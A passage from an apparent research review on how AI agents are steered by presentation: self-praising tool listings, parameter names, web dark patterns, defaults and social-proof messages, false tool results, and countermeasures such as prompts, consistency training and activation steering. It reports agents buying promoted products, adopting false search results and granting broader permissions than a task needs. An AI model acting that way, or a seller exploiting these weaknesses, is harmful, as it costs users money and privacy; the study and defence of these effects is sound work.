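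If two tools are equally good, the user loses nothing when the agent picks the one whose own text praises it. Wang therefore also tested cases in which one tool could not do the job. When that tool covered the wrong region or language, neither model ever picked it, with or without praise. When its numerical limit was too low for the task, praise raised how often GPT-5.4-nano picked it from 16% to 51%, and how often GPT-5.4-mini did from 0% to 21%.

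The mistakes were most common when the comparison required more than reading one number. Asked to handle a 300 MB file, GPT-5.4-nano picked a praised tool with a 5 MB limit over one with a 2 GB limit in 80% of trials, compared with 50% without the praise. Asked to email 120 people, it picked a praised tool limited to three recipients in 20% of trials. GPT-5.4-mini made such mistakes only in web search, where the task needed 15 sources and the praised tool returned five.

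How often the models picked the capable tool also depended on whether the listing gave the limits in prose or in separate labelled fields, as the table shows.

| Format of the limits | Praise on the weaker tool | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | No | 84% | 100% |
| Prose | Yes | 49% | 79% |
| Fields | No | 88% | 100% |
| Fields | Yes | 75% | 75% |

GPT-5.4-nano compared limits written in prose quite well when no praise appeared next to them. When praise was present, putting the limits in fields recovered much of the loss for GPT-5.4-nano but none for GPT-5.4-mini. Removing the praise worked for both models.

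Wang separated numerical limits from other limits after seeing the data, and the split is based on few applications. The models were also small and limited to 64-token responses, too short for lengthy reasoning. Larger models leaned the same way in an earlier, exploratory experiment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked a listing full of sales language over a neutral one in 68% of trials, and DeepSeek-V3 did so in 95%. The sales-heavy listings were also longer and implied capabilities, so praise alone may not explain the preference.

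### The part of the listing nobody writes as advertising

A tool's listing also specifies its parameters, the fields that an agent has to fill in. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) found that these fields affected tool choice more than names or descriptions did. They tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting applications to tools, and changed one part of the listing at a time.

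Parameter names can determine whether an agent uses a tool. When an email tool's address field was named "recipient_id" instead of "to", the models picked it in only 1% to 10% of trials against a tool that kept "to". When the field was named "receiver", they picked it in 35% to 51%. The likely reason is that "recipient_id" suggests an internal number, while the user had supplied an email address. If so, the models guessed sensibly about which tool would work, and the provider lost business because of a careless name.

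The models also tended to prefer tools whose descriptions explained the parameters, and tools with separate fields over tools that packed everything into one object. When two tools for placing orders differed only in their names, all five models picked the first one in at least 92% of trials. But when the user explicitly asked for a copy to go to a second person and only one tool had a field for it, every model picked that tool in every valid trial, even when it came second.

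Li and colleagues' finding about parameters seems to contradict Blankenstein and colleagues, who found that changing parameters had the least effect of any edit they tried. But they scrambled only the parameters' descriptions, while Li and colleagues changed the names and structure. The tools in Blankenstein's study also differed in many other ways, so the models had other information to base their choices on.

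### Do agents fall for dark patterns more than people do?

Cuvin and colleagues built 700 web tasks, 600 on generated sites and 100 on saved copies of real ones. Each task has a goal, such as buying a bouquet for under $30, and a trick that the agent can avoid, such as a pre-ticked box for premium shipping. Without the tricks, the agents completed almost all of the generated tasks and never caused the unwanted outcome.

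With the tricks in place, the six agents caused the unwanted outcome in 60% to 79% of attempts on the generated sites and 55% to 71% on the real ones. For 200 human participants, the rates were 31% and 33%. The paper's headline figure of "over 70%" is accurate for four of the six agents on the generated sites but only one on the real ones.

Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) found no such gap in *SusBench*. They used a browser extension to add dark patterns to 55 live websites and wrote 313 tasks that would expose a user to them. The 29 participants believed they were in a study of online shopping, and 25 thought the added elements were part of the original sites. The table compares how often people and three models fell for the dark patterns in the two studies.

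| Who used the site | DECEPTICON, generated sites | DECEPTICON, real sites | SusBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.8% | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.6% | 68.0% | 36.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3% | 67.5% | 34.0% |
| People | 31.0% | 33.4% | 32.5% |

People did about equally badly in both studies, but the agents' rates in SusBench were about half of those in DECEPTICON. One possible reason is the software around the model. All three models in the SusBench column ran in Browser Use, an open-source program that gives the model both a screenshot and a list of the page's elements. In DECEPTICON, the only agent in Browser Use, an o3 agent, had the lowest rate. Cuvin and colleagues attribute the weakness mainly to the models, but their main comparison did not run any model in two programs, so it cannot separate the model's effect from the program's.

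DECEPTICON and SusBench also used different tricks. Agents in DECEPTICON fell for false signs of popularity in 60% to 94% of attempts, while those in SusBench avoided them about 93% of the time. In the SusBench example that Guo and colleagues give, the fake popularity message promotes a free trial, which the agent can decline. Some DECEPTICON tasks ask the agent to choose a product, such as "the best Air Fryer", while the page promotes one model. Choosing the promoted model is much like choosing a product for its badge, and it is less obvious that the user would object to this than to an unrequested free trial.

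In SusBench, agents and people had trouble with the same designs. Averaged over both groups, they avoided trick wording 45% of the time, preselected options 29% and hidden information 11%. The last figure reflects a strict rule under which participants failed if they never clicked on a line such as "See extra fee of the product", even if the rest of the purchase went well. Emotional pressure and oversized buttons rarely worked. The similarity between agents and people is only approximate, since the study tested 29 young, well-educated people on 10 to 20 tasks each, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

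Which tricks worked depended on what the agent could see. Agents that received only screenshots dismissed advertising pop-ups 66% of the time, while those in Browser Use did so 93% to 100% of the time, probably because its list of page elements included the barely visible close button. The screenshot agents did better with advertisements disguised as ordinary buttons, avoiding 84% of them, while the Browser Use agents avoided 45% to 69%. In one case that Guo and colleagues examined, Browser Use, which prepares the page for the model, had marked the button but left out the small word "Advertisement" above it.

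### Are more capable models easier to trick?

Cuvin and colleagues report that dark patterns worked better on larger models and on models that reasoned more. The rate of unwanted outcomes rose from 38.5% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL to 73.7% for the 72-billion-parameter version. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose from 37.6% with a limit of 256 reasoning tokens to 71.2% with a limit of 16,384, but more reasoning made no difference for o3.

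A weak model may avoid a trick only because it never reaches it. The smallest Qwen model completed 11.7% of the tasks, and in at least half of its attempts it neither completed the task nor triggered the trick. For the largest model, the completion rate and the rate of triggering the trick add up to more than 100%, so it sometimes did both. Part of the rise therefore probably comes from larger models reaching checkouts and forms that smaller ones never reached. Measuring how much would require counting only the attempts in which the agent encountered the trick.

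Reasoning can also directly harm an agent's decisions. With few reasoning tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash closed a pop-up promoting a certain air fryer, called it "classic marketing" and bought a different one. With many reasoning tokens, it closed the same pop-up but later cited it as a possible sign of quality and bought the advertised air fryer.

Newer models still fall for such designs, though the tests use different tasks. Yang, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Before Acting, Change the State*, ran GPT-5.6 Luna on a collection of deceptive pages called TrickyArena. The model fell for 29.5% of the tricks when each page had one, compared with a cited average of 41% for six earlier agents. When a task had several tricks, at least one succeeded in 54.4% of cases. In a second collection, WebDecept, the rate was 37.5% overall and 17.8% in the tasks for which the test specifies a safe way to finish.

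An agent can also complete a task while granting more access than the task needs. *Visual Authority Drift* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on pages where they have to grant a permission. For a task that needs one photo, for example, the agent could grant access to that photo, to the whole library or to nothing. When the page highlighted and preselected the broadest option, GPT-6 Luna completed every task but granted only the necessary access in 40% of them. With highlighting alone, the figure was 64%. For the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, it fell from 72% on a neutral page to 12%. A test that checks only whether the agent finished the task would miss the excess access.

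Preselection can also protect the user. When the page preselected the narrowest sufficient permission, Qwen3.5-9B always granted the right access. Wang and colleagues treat these pages as ordinary interface design, which is often hard to tell apart from unlawful manipulation.

Neither GPT-5.6 Luna nor GPT-6 Luna was run on the DECEPTICON tasks in these tests, so the results can't establish whether greater capability makes agents easier to trick. But they make it unlikely that the problem will disappear as models get better at completing tasks.

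### Do competing sellers cancel each other out?

If every provider praises its tool, praise should stop giving anyone an advantage. Wang describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each player's best choice leaves all of them worse off. Suppose two equally good tools each get half the calls, and praise multiplies a tool's odds of selection by κ. If only one provider uses praise, its share rises to κ / (κ + 1), or 96% with the estimate of κ = 23 for GPT-5.4-nano. If both use it, each share returns to 50%.

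The gain from praise is the same whatever the rival does:

gain = κ / (κ + 1) − ½ = (κ − 1) / (2(κ + 1))

For κ = 23, the gain from praise is 46% of all calls, or 92% of the half that each provider would get anyway, so praise is worth paying for if it costs less than 92% of the income from that half. Both providers therefore pay for it, and neither gains anything. For GPT-5.4-mini, where κ is estimated at 10, the limit is 82%.

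The model assumes that both providers write equally effective praise. In Allouah and colleagues' shop, some rewrites gained more than 20 points and most produced no detectable gain, so the effects would not cancel exactly. A rewrite that works on one buying model may also fail on another, which favours sellers who can afford to test several models and retest after each update. But only one seller at a time changed its listing in that experiment, and neither Allouah and colleagues nor Wang tested what happens when all sellers do, so cancellation remains a prediction.

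The advantage of being listed first cannot cancel out across providers, because only one listing can hold that place. Whoever controls the order can sell the place, and so benefits when providers compete for it. The prisoner's dilemma disappears only if the registry hides sales text from the agent and randomises the order, because providers then have no reason to pay for sales text.

The effect on users depends on whether sellers compete with empty praise or clearer facts. Empty praise does users little harm when the tools are equally good, apart from any marketing costs that providers pass on, but it hurts them when it draws attention away from a limit that matters. If providers respond to agents by explaining their tools' parameters and stating their limits, agents will make fewer mistakes, which can help everybody even if no provider gains an advantage.

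Deceptive design still harms users when competing sellers all use it. A hotel that preselects a paid breakfast gains at the guest's expense rather than a rival's, so if two hotels both do it, guests pay extra whichever they choose. Competition would discourage the practice if agents noticed such charges and booked elsewhere, but the agents in SusBench uncovered hidden information in only 8% to 15% of cases.

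## Do more reasoning and explicit instructions protect the agent?

People who run an agent usually can't change the pages that sellers write, but they can let the model reason for longer before it acts and add instructions to its prompt. Researchers have found that more reasoning weakens some kinds of steering and strengthens others, and that some instructions work much better than others.

### A grocery store with reasoning on and off

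Halimeh and colleagues adapted an online shopping experiment that Ingendahl and colleagues ran on people in 2021. Each agent had to use a simulated store to buy groceries for a meal with friends. The store had six categories (tomatoes, bananas, bread, coffee beans, milk and pasta), each with two products side by side, and the agent had to select its "preferred" product in each. It could change its choices on a summary page before confirming them.

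In the control condition, the store showed the products without highlighting any. In the default condition, it preselected one product in each category. In the social influence condition, it presented one product in each category as having the highest customer satisfaction rate. The experimenters shuffled the positions and steered half of the agents towards one set of products and half towards the other, so agents that ignored the steering would pick the target product 50% of the time.

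The experiment tested six models, each with reasoning either off or set to high. It used 100 agents for every combination of model, condition and reasoning setting, for a total of 3,600 agents and 21,600 choices.

In the control condition, a typical agent picked the target about half the time, with or without reasoning. The default raised this to 92% without reasoning and 86% with it. The satisfaction message raised it to 96% without reasoning and 98% with it. Reasoning therefore weakened the effect of the default and strengthened that of the message, but both effects remained large.

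These changes look larger in odds than in percentage points. High reasoning multiplied the odds of keeping the default by 0.51 and the odds of following the message by 1.71. Halimeh and colleagues describe the second change as a rise in susceptibility of about 70%. That is correct for odds, but when a rate is near 100%, a small change in it produces a large change in the odds. The rate of keeping the default fell by about 6 percentage points, and the rate of following the message rose by about 2.

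### Larger and smaller models

The models differ greatly from one another, which the averages don't show. The table gives the estimated share of choices that went to the target product, rounded to the nearest per cent. The first model from each company is its flagship and the second is a smaller variant.

| Model | Default, no reasoning | Default, high reasoning | Message, no reasoning | Message, high reasoning |
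|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 73% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 89% | 88% | 91% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 48% | 98% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93% | 88% | 83% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 99% | 97% | 100% |

Reasoning completely protected Gemini 3.5 Flash from the default, since its 48% rate of keeping the default is what one would expect from an agent that ignored it. Reasoning helped GPT-5.4 somewhat and hardly changed Claude Sonnet 4.6. High reasoning multiplied the odds of keeping the default by 0.39 for the three flagships together, compared with 0.77 for the smaller models. With the satisfaction message, high reasoning doubled the odds for the smaller models and had no clear effect on the flagships.

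With more reasoning, GPT-5.4 and the two Gemini models became less likely to keep the default, while GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 became more likely to follow the message. Both changes appear in the average across models, but no single model clearly shows both, so there is little reason to expect both from turning up the reasoning on a particular model.

Part of the reason, as Halimeh and colleagues explain, is that several models had little room to change. Flagship models followed the message in at least 98% of choices without any reasoning, so reasoning could hardly increase that rate. The researchers had not predicted the differences by size and treat them as exploratory.

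### Two processes, or a search for reasons?

The predictions came from dual-process theory, which holds that people have a fast, automatic way of deciding (System 1) and a slow, effortful one (System 2). Defaults work on System 1 because keeping a preselected option takes no thought, while a message about other customers works on System 2 because it has no effect unless the reader thinks about it. Halimeh and colleagues use a model without reasoning as a stand-in for System 1 and a model with high reasoning for System 2. They apply the analogy only to behaviour and don't claim that agents have two such systems.

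To check the stand-in, they had the models count letters in words such as "waspbewwy", which takes people deliberate effort. Accuracy rose from 80.3% without reasoning to 99.3% with it, but both Claude models were always right with or without reasoning. With reasoning off, Claude Haiku 4.5 still spelled the word out in all of its visible answers and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 87%, compared with 5% for GPT-5.4. Switching reasoning off doesn't stop a model from working step by step in its answer. Reasoning may have had a small effect on the Claude models only because the switch changed little about how they worked.

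The experiment shows that the reasoning setting changes how strongly a default or a message steers an agent. It can't show that two processes are responsible, because a simpler explanation predicts the same results. An agent that reasons looks for grounds to prefer one product. A message reporting a high satisfaction rate provides them, because it is a claim about quality, but preselection doesn't. On this view, following the message more often isn't necessarily a loss of robustness, just as it isn't necessarily a mistake to trust an endorsement of one of two equal products.

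The grocery experiment used only one default and one message, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations. A social message that carries no information about quality, such as how many people had looked at a product, could separate them. Dual-process theory predicts that reasoning would also strengthen the effect of this message, while an agent looking for good reasons should learn to discount it.

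Other results fit the idea that models use extra reasoning to search for reasons. Wadi and Ma found that more reasoning effort reduced the effect of position on a page, which is usually a poor guide to quality. In DECEPTICON, Gemini 2.5 Flash cited a promotional pop-up as a possible sign of quality only when it had many reasoning tokens.

Reasoning can also help an agent reject false evidence, especially if it has something to compare the evidence with. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B adopted 63.1% of plausible false search results, compared with 81.9% for the version without reasoning. For false code results, the rates were 39.4% and 52.2%. The larger Qwen3-235B improved by similar amounts, but both reasoning models still adopted more than half of the false search results.

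### Telling the agent to ignore position

If more reasoning doesn't remove a bias, the next thing to try is telling the agent about it. Allouah and colleagues added two sentences to the prompt in their mock shop, telling the agent not to be influenced by the position of the product and to judge products only by their title or description, price, ratings, number of reviews "and perhaps tags".

The instruction helped little on the web page. Without it, being in the top row multiplied a product's odds of being picked by 3.5 for Claude Sonnet 4, 2.9 for GPT-4.1 and 1.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. With it, the multipliers were 2.8, 2.7 and 1.5, so all three models still clearly favoured the top row. Allouah and colleagues report a statistically significant change only for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the drop for Claude Sonnet 4 is probably also real, because it is about three times its standard error, calculated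 from their published errors.

Allouah and colleagues say the instruction reduced position effects in the JSON list but did not eliminate them. The first record's odds of being chosen, relative to the last record's, fell from 2.9 to 2.1 for GPT-4.1 but only from 7.5 to 7.0 for Claude Sonnet 4, although Claude also lost some of its preference for the second and third records. Gemini 2.5 Flash had favoured the third record, whose odds fell from 2.0 to 1.7, but the sample for this model was too small to establish a change.

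The instruction had a much larger effect on how agents responded to the "Overall Pick" tag, though it barely mentioned tags, than on the behavior it directly banned. In the JSON list, the tag had multiplied a product's odds by 12.7 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 11.3 for GPT-4.1. With the new prompt, it multiplied them by 4.4 and 3.3. The likely reason is that the instruction's second sentence listed what the agent should use and put tags last, with a "perhaps".

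### Telling the agent what the user wants

Allouah and colleagues also tested a longer prompt that kept both sentences and added that the user was price sensitive. To compare the prompts, we can again calculate how much more a seller in the top row could charge and still be chosen as often as a seller in the row below. The table uses the web page runs from September 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the top row much more strongly than in the August runs used for the earlier figures.

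| Model | Original prompt | Ignore position | Ignore position, user is price sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 105% | 80% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97% | 75% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | 23% | −3% |

With the price-sensitive user, Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly favoured the bottom row, but Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 still preferred the top one. GPT-4.1's coefficient for the top row fell from 1.076 to 0.616, while its price coefficient went from −1.586 to −9.243. A 10% discount therefore added 0.97 to a product's score, more than the top row did, whereas under the original prompt it added only 0.17, far less than the top row. A clear goal can thus make the bias change the agent's choice less often, even if some of the bias remains.

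The same change reduced the weight of every other factor. GPT-4.1 had treated an extra 0.1 stars of rating as worth a 64% higher price, but only a 5% higher price when the user was price-sensitive. A shopper on a budget may want this, but the prompt described the user only as sensitive to price and didn't specify how much quality they would give up.

Cherep and colleagues found a stronger version of the same pattern when they described users to six of the models in their online shop. If the user didn't trust expert recommendations, the inserted sentences had almost no effect on the agents' choices, and occasionally a slightly negative one, while price and rating still mattered. If the user highly valued expert recommendations, the agents almost always bought the recommended product and largely stopped responding to price and rating.

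Other preferences had similar effects. For instance, price mattered more when the user cared little about other customers' opinions. Cherep and colleagues compare these descriptions to switches because a single sentence can replace one rule for choosing with another. But a person who says they value expert advice rarely means they would buy the recommended headphones at any price.

### Telling the agent how to decide

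A prompt can also prescribe a method without stating any preference. In the basket game, Cherep and colleagues told eight older models to think step by step, which in most cases barely changed how many cells they revealed. In another condition, the prompt included 12 complete games played by people. With these examples, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o3-mini revealed cells in a more human-like way in games without a recommended basket.

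Neither method resolved the models' sensitivity to nudges. But the examples were unlikely to teach the models to resist. In the default games, six of the 12 examples included a recommendation, which the human player accepted three times and declined three times. The study didn't include examples chosen to show when a default is worth checking, so better examples might still help.

Xiao and Yu studied a different problem from the order of search results. In their tests, a user asks a question, suggests a wrong answer and adds, "I'm not sure — can you check?" They tried two instructions about gathering evidence. One told the agent to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis before answering. The other told it to open at least one source supporting each candidate answer it had seen.

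The wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 42 to 44 percentage points for the two GPT-5.6 models, by 34 for Qwen3-Next and by 15 to 22 for Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5. It had no detectable effect on Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. The affected models failed at different points. The GPT-5.6 models often ran searches that never returned the opposing documents. Qwen3-Next usually had them in its results but opened them less often. The other three mostly opened them but still answered wrongly more often.

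The instruction to look for opposing evidence had very different effects on three of these models:

| Model | Change in runs that opened an opposing document | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 pp | +23.0 pp |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 pp | +30.1 pp |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 pp | −10.5 pp |

With the instruction, Qwen3-Next seems to have opened the document it had been missing and corrected its answer. GLM-5 already opened such documents in most runs, so the instruction must have changed something else, perhaps how it weighed them. MiniMax M2.5 opened more of them but did worse. The instruction to read both sides barely changed Qwen3-Next's accuracy.

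Counting opened documents is therefore a poor way to judge such an instruction. Xiao and Yu call these tests exploratory and suggest that the right instruction may depend on where a model fails. That seems plausible, but developers would then have to test every model before choosing its prompt. It is also unknown whether either instruction would help when the wrong document is merely listed first.

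### Telling the agent to check the tool

Instructions to verify what a tool returns have helped more consistently. When Yang and colleagues added them to the prompt, agents adopted fewer false results from all three tools on average, and their accuracy stayed largely the same when the tools returned correct results. Yang and colleagues conclude that these instructions offered the best balance of the remedies they tried.

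Accuracy when the tool results are correct matters as much as the drop in adoption of false ones, because an agent that distrusted every tool would lose the benefit of using them. An agent's ability to verify a result also depends on the tool. It can redo a calculation, but when every relevant search result contains the same false answer, as in these experiments, another search won't reveal the error, and the agent can only check the answer against its memory.

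Even a small loss of accuracy can outweigh the benefit if the tool rarely fails. Suppose an instruction prevents 20 wrong answers for every 100 false results and causes 2 wrong answers for every 100 correct ones. If q is the share of results that are false, the two effects cancel when

20 × q = 2 × (1 − q)

which gives q = 1/11, or about 9%. With these invented numbers, the instruction would improve accuracy for a tool that is wrong more than 9% of the time and reduce it for a more reliable tool. An operator might still want it where a wrong answer is much more costly when it comes from a false result, for example because an attacker chose it.

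### Is it better to name the goal than the bias?

Several of these results suggest that an instruction works better if it tells the agent what to do, like the one in Li and colleagues' tests that named the record to open first. A stated preference for low prices gives the agent a basis for choosing, whereas "ignore position" rules one out without supplying another.

Another possible reason is that a model may be unable to detect the influence of position. An agent that prefers the top row can attribute its choice to the product's rating or brand, so its reasoning may contain no obvious error to correct. A badge or an expert's recommendation, however, is text that the agent can identify and ignore. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

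The evidence doesn't establish that naming the goal works better than naming the cue to ignore. Allouah and colleagues never tested the sentence about price without the instruction to ignore position, so the improvement could depend on having both. The experiment with user descriptions even suggests the opposite, because the sentence that nearly removed the effect of endorsements named the cue that the user distrusted and stated no goal. That sentence may have worked where "ignore position" failed because the cue was different, or because it described the user instead of giving an order.

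A direct test would use one bias, one set of products and four prompts: one that names the bias, one that states the goal, one that does both, and one that does neither. It should include cases where the stated goal doesn't determine the choice, since a preference for low prices can't protect an agent choosing between two products at the same price.

Researchers could also test more precise goals. The descriptions in these experiments were vague, such as "The user is on a tight budget", and the agents turned them into rigid rules. A traveller could instead say that they would pay up to €10 more per night for an extra 0.3 of guest rating. This would tell the agent how to trade one attribute against another, and might protect it as a clear goal does without making it ignore the other attributes.

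## Can robustness be trained into models or designed into tools?

Prompting does little to reduce some effects, as Allouah and colleagues found with position. Developers can also train the model to respond less to presentation, or redesign the tool so that a biased agent does less harm.

### How consistency training works

Consistency training teaches a model to answer two versions of an input in the same way. It has four steps:

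1. Take a clean input and make a second version that adds a cue the model should ignore.
2. Let the model answer the clean input, and save the answer.
3. Give the model the second version and calculate the probability it assigns to the saved answer.
4. Adjust the model's weights to raise that probability, and repeat with thousands of other pairs.

If x′ is the version with the cue and y is the saved answer, training minimises

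loss = −log P(y | x′)

Nobody has to know the right answer, because the model's own answer to the clean input is the target.

Suppose a model answers "Alba" when a tool lists the hotels as Alba, Brisa, Cais, but gives Alba a probability of 20% when the list is reversed. The loss on that answer for the reversed list is −ln 0.2 = 1.61. If training raises the probability to 60%, the loss falls to 0.51.

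In this example, if the model chose Alba only because it came first, training it to pick Alba from the reversed list teaches it to favour last place. A developer can avoid this by choosing the original order and the training order independently at random. The saved answers are then spread evenly over all positions, and the model minimises its loss by giving each hotel its average probability over all orders.

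### Suggestions are easier to ignore than positions

*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method by training GPT-3.5 Turbo on multiple-choice questions in which the user suggested an answer. On new kinds of questions, a wrong suggestion made the model choose that answer 23 percentage points more often before training and 3 points more often afterward. Some biases absent from the training data also shrank. For example, the effect of an irrelevant fact about one option fell from 14 points to 6.

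Position was an exception. The model judged which of two texts was better, and swapping their order changed its verdict in 51% of cases. Training the model to resist suggestions lowered this only to 49%, and ordinary further training lowered it as much. Chua and colleagues suspect that position is harder to ignore because the model can't learn to skip it as it would a piece of text. But they never trained the model on swapped orders, so the result shows only that learning to resist suggestions does not help with position.

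Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, a Google DeepMind study, applied the method to newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also tested a variant that matches the model's internal activations instead of its words:

loss = average of ‖h(x′) − h₀(x)‖²

Here h₀(x) is the original model's activations on the clean input, and h(x′) is the trained model's activations on the version with the cue. The average covers all layers and the text that both inputs end with. The two methods reduced agreement with users' wrong suggestions about equally well. Matching words worked much better against jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in text designed to get past a model's safeguards. In one test, it cut their success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. The model also became more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked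 harmful.

When there is no clean order to train towards, a known right answer can serve as the target instead. In *Stable-RAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave small models questions with five documents in all 120 possible orders. They grouped the orders by the model's activations just before it answered, and generated one answer per group to save time. When a model was right in some orders and wrong in others, they trained it to prefer its most common right answer to its most common wrong one. Average accuracy on three sets of questions rose from 45.7% to at least 52.3% for Llama 3 8B, and from 48.1% to at least 50.3% for Qwen3-8B.

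Order may not account for the whole gain, because the training also supplied correct answers that the model had missed in every order. The models got their documents in the prompt and had no tools. The method can't be used directly for a choice between Alba and Brisa, because that choice may have no right answer.

### Training agents on altered tools

Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, applied consistency training to agents, but they varied the list of available tools, not what the tools return. They gave every tool a neutral name such as "function_01" and paired each list with an altered copy. The copy had a new order and new neutral names, and it added an inferior twin of every tool, for example one whose description called it slower. Training rewarded correct calls and penalised differences between the model's choices in the two lists:

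penalty = sum over tools of p′ · log(p′ / p)

where p is the probability of calling a tool in the original list and p′ is the probability of calling the same tool in the copy. If a model picks the right one of two tools with a probability of 80% in the original and 50% in the copy, the penalty is 0.22. It is zero when the probabilities match.

The table shows how often two small models made the correct call. The altered tests contained changes that the training did not, such as typing errors in the request, decoy tools, and cheaper or faster equivalents of the right tool.

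| Training | Qwen2.5-3B, original | Qwen2.5-3B, altered | Qwen3.5-4B, original | Qwen3.5-4B, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.3% | 40.6% | 84.8% | 76.4% |
| Neutral names and varied lists | 74.0% | 54.2% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| The same with the consistency penalty | 74.9% | 56.1% | 85.0% | 80.7% |

Most of the gain came from the neutral names and varied lists, and the penalty added one or two points. In longer customer service tasks, the consistency-trained Qwen3.5-4B's performance dropped less when the tools were altered, but the version with ordinary training still did better overall, even with altered tools.

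The alterations have to be chosen carefully. When Tajdini and colleagues added only one near-duplicate tool to each training list and did not shuffle the order, the model came to rely on position. When asked for a cheap or fast tool, it made the correct call in 70.8% of cases if the right tool came first and in 16.5% if the worse tool came first.

Other teams have used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on tasks with altered requests, tool lists, and stated costs and response times. Misleading names and descriptions lowered its accuracy by 33.1 points, compared with 45.0 points for the ordinarily trained version. The drop in accuracy when a tool call failed at first also shrank, from 31.5 to 23.1 points. The training contained no failed calls, so the model had apparently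 learned to give up less easily in general.

In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) altered what tools returned during training. In up to half of the practice runs, they made tools fail, cut their outputs short, or added misleading or redundant information. They also made some simulated users vague or inconsistent. They increased the difficulty whenever the disturbances lowered the success rate by less than 5 points. In tests with similar disturbances, the success rates of two Qwen3 models were 1 to 7 points higher than after the same kind of training without disturbances.

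Most of these disturbances change or remove facts, so the gains don't show that an agent will choose the same hotel when the list is reversed. No one appears to have trained agents on tool outputs with randomised order, badges or wording and then measured whether these features still steered the agents' choices.

### The danger of ignoring too much

Irpan and colleagues warn that a model trained to ignore irrelevant information might also learn to ignore relevant information. They saw little sign of this in their instruction-following tests, but say the tests were not exhaustive. The title of a later paper, *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026), describes the same risk.

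This could make an agent less accurate, because badges and rankings are often informative. Suppose two search results contradict each other, and the one marked "verified" is right in 80% of such cases. An agent with no other evidence is right 80% of the time if it uses the label, but only 50% of the time if it has been trained to ignore it. Chua and colleagues chose the users' suggestions at random, so ignoring them was the correct policy in their training data, but it would be a poor policy with a user who knows the subject.

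One solution is to include examples in which the answer should change. The inferior twins serve this purpose, because a model has to use the descriptions to tell which tool is slower. Without the twins, accuracy on requests for a cheap or fast tool fell from 53.6% to 48.1%. A developer could similarly mix shuffled hotel lists, where the choice should stay the same, with lists in which Brisa's price has risen to €139, where the choice should often change. Nobody seems to have tried this with tool outputs.

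### Training a model to doubt false results

Yang and colleagues tested whether three methods of further training make agents built on three open models less likely to adopt false search results. The first method trained the model to imitate successful runs, including some in which an agent had resisted a false result. The second, preference training, used two answers to the same false result and made the model more likely to give the one that resisted it. The third, reinforcement learning, rewarded correct answers whether the search results were true or false. Each cell shows the adoption rate for false results, followed by accuracy with true ones.

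| Model | Before | Imitation | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 83.1% / 92.8% | 78.6% / 90.7% | 78.4% / 91.1% | 80.6% / 92.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.8% / 94.5% | 78.6% / 85.6% | 67.4% / 93.8% | 71.3% / 94.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 67.2% / 95.5% | 71.6% / 91.9% | 66.1% / 95.2% | 68.1% / 95.5% |

Only preference training lowered adoption in all three models, and by just 1 to 5 points. Imitation raised adoption and lowered accuracy in two of the models. A fourth method, tested on the smaller Gemma-4-12B, had the same effect.

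These results may be so weak because the task left little to learn. No search returned the right answer, and training a model to be sceptical of search results doesn't teach it who the German chancellor is. Training might help more when the model can find the right answer by searching again.

### Steering a model while it runs

Developers can also change a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. Yang and colleagues tried this with false code results. A simple classifier that read the activations after the first output distinguished false outputs from correct ones almost perfectly in all three models. So the models contain information that separates the two, even when they go on to report the false number.

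Yang and colleagues calculated the average difference between a model's activations after false and correct tool outputs, and added a multiple of it to the activations while the model wrote its answer. Models then generally adopted fewer false numbers. With a moderate multiple, Qwen3-30B also gave more correct answers when the tool was wrong and lost no accuracy when the tool was right. The other two models didn't gain as much accuracy, presumably because they often replaced one wrong number with another. With the largest multiple, all three models became less accurate even when the tool was right.

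Hwang and colleagues used a similar method, called VALIGN, to make decisions less sensitive to framing. It combines three changes:

- A prompt tells the model to step back from urgency and vividness and let its core values guide it.
- A vector w, taken from the model's activations when asked what values it bases decisions on, shifts its activations towards those values.
- A projection removes the part of the activations that lies along four directions, v₁ to v₄, in which vividness and time horizon change them most.

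For an activation h and a steering strength α, the last two steps are

g = h + αw

h′ = g − sum over i of (g · vᵢ)vᵢ

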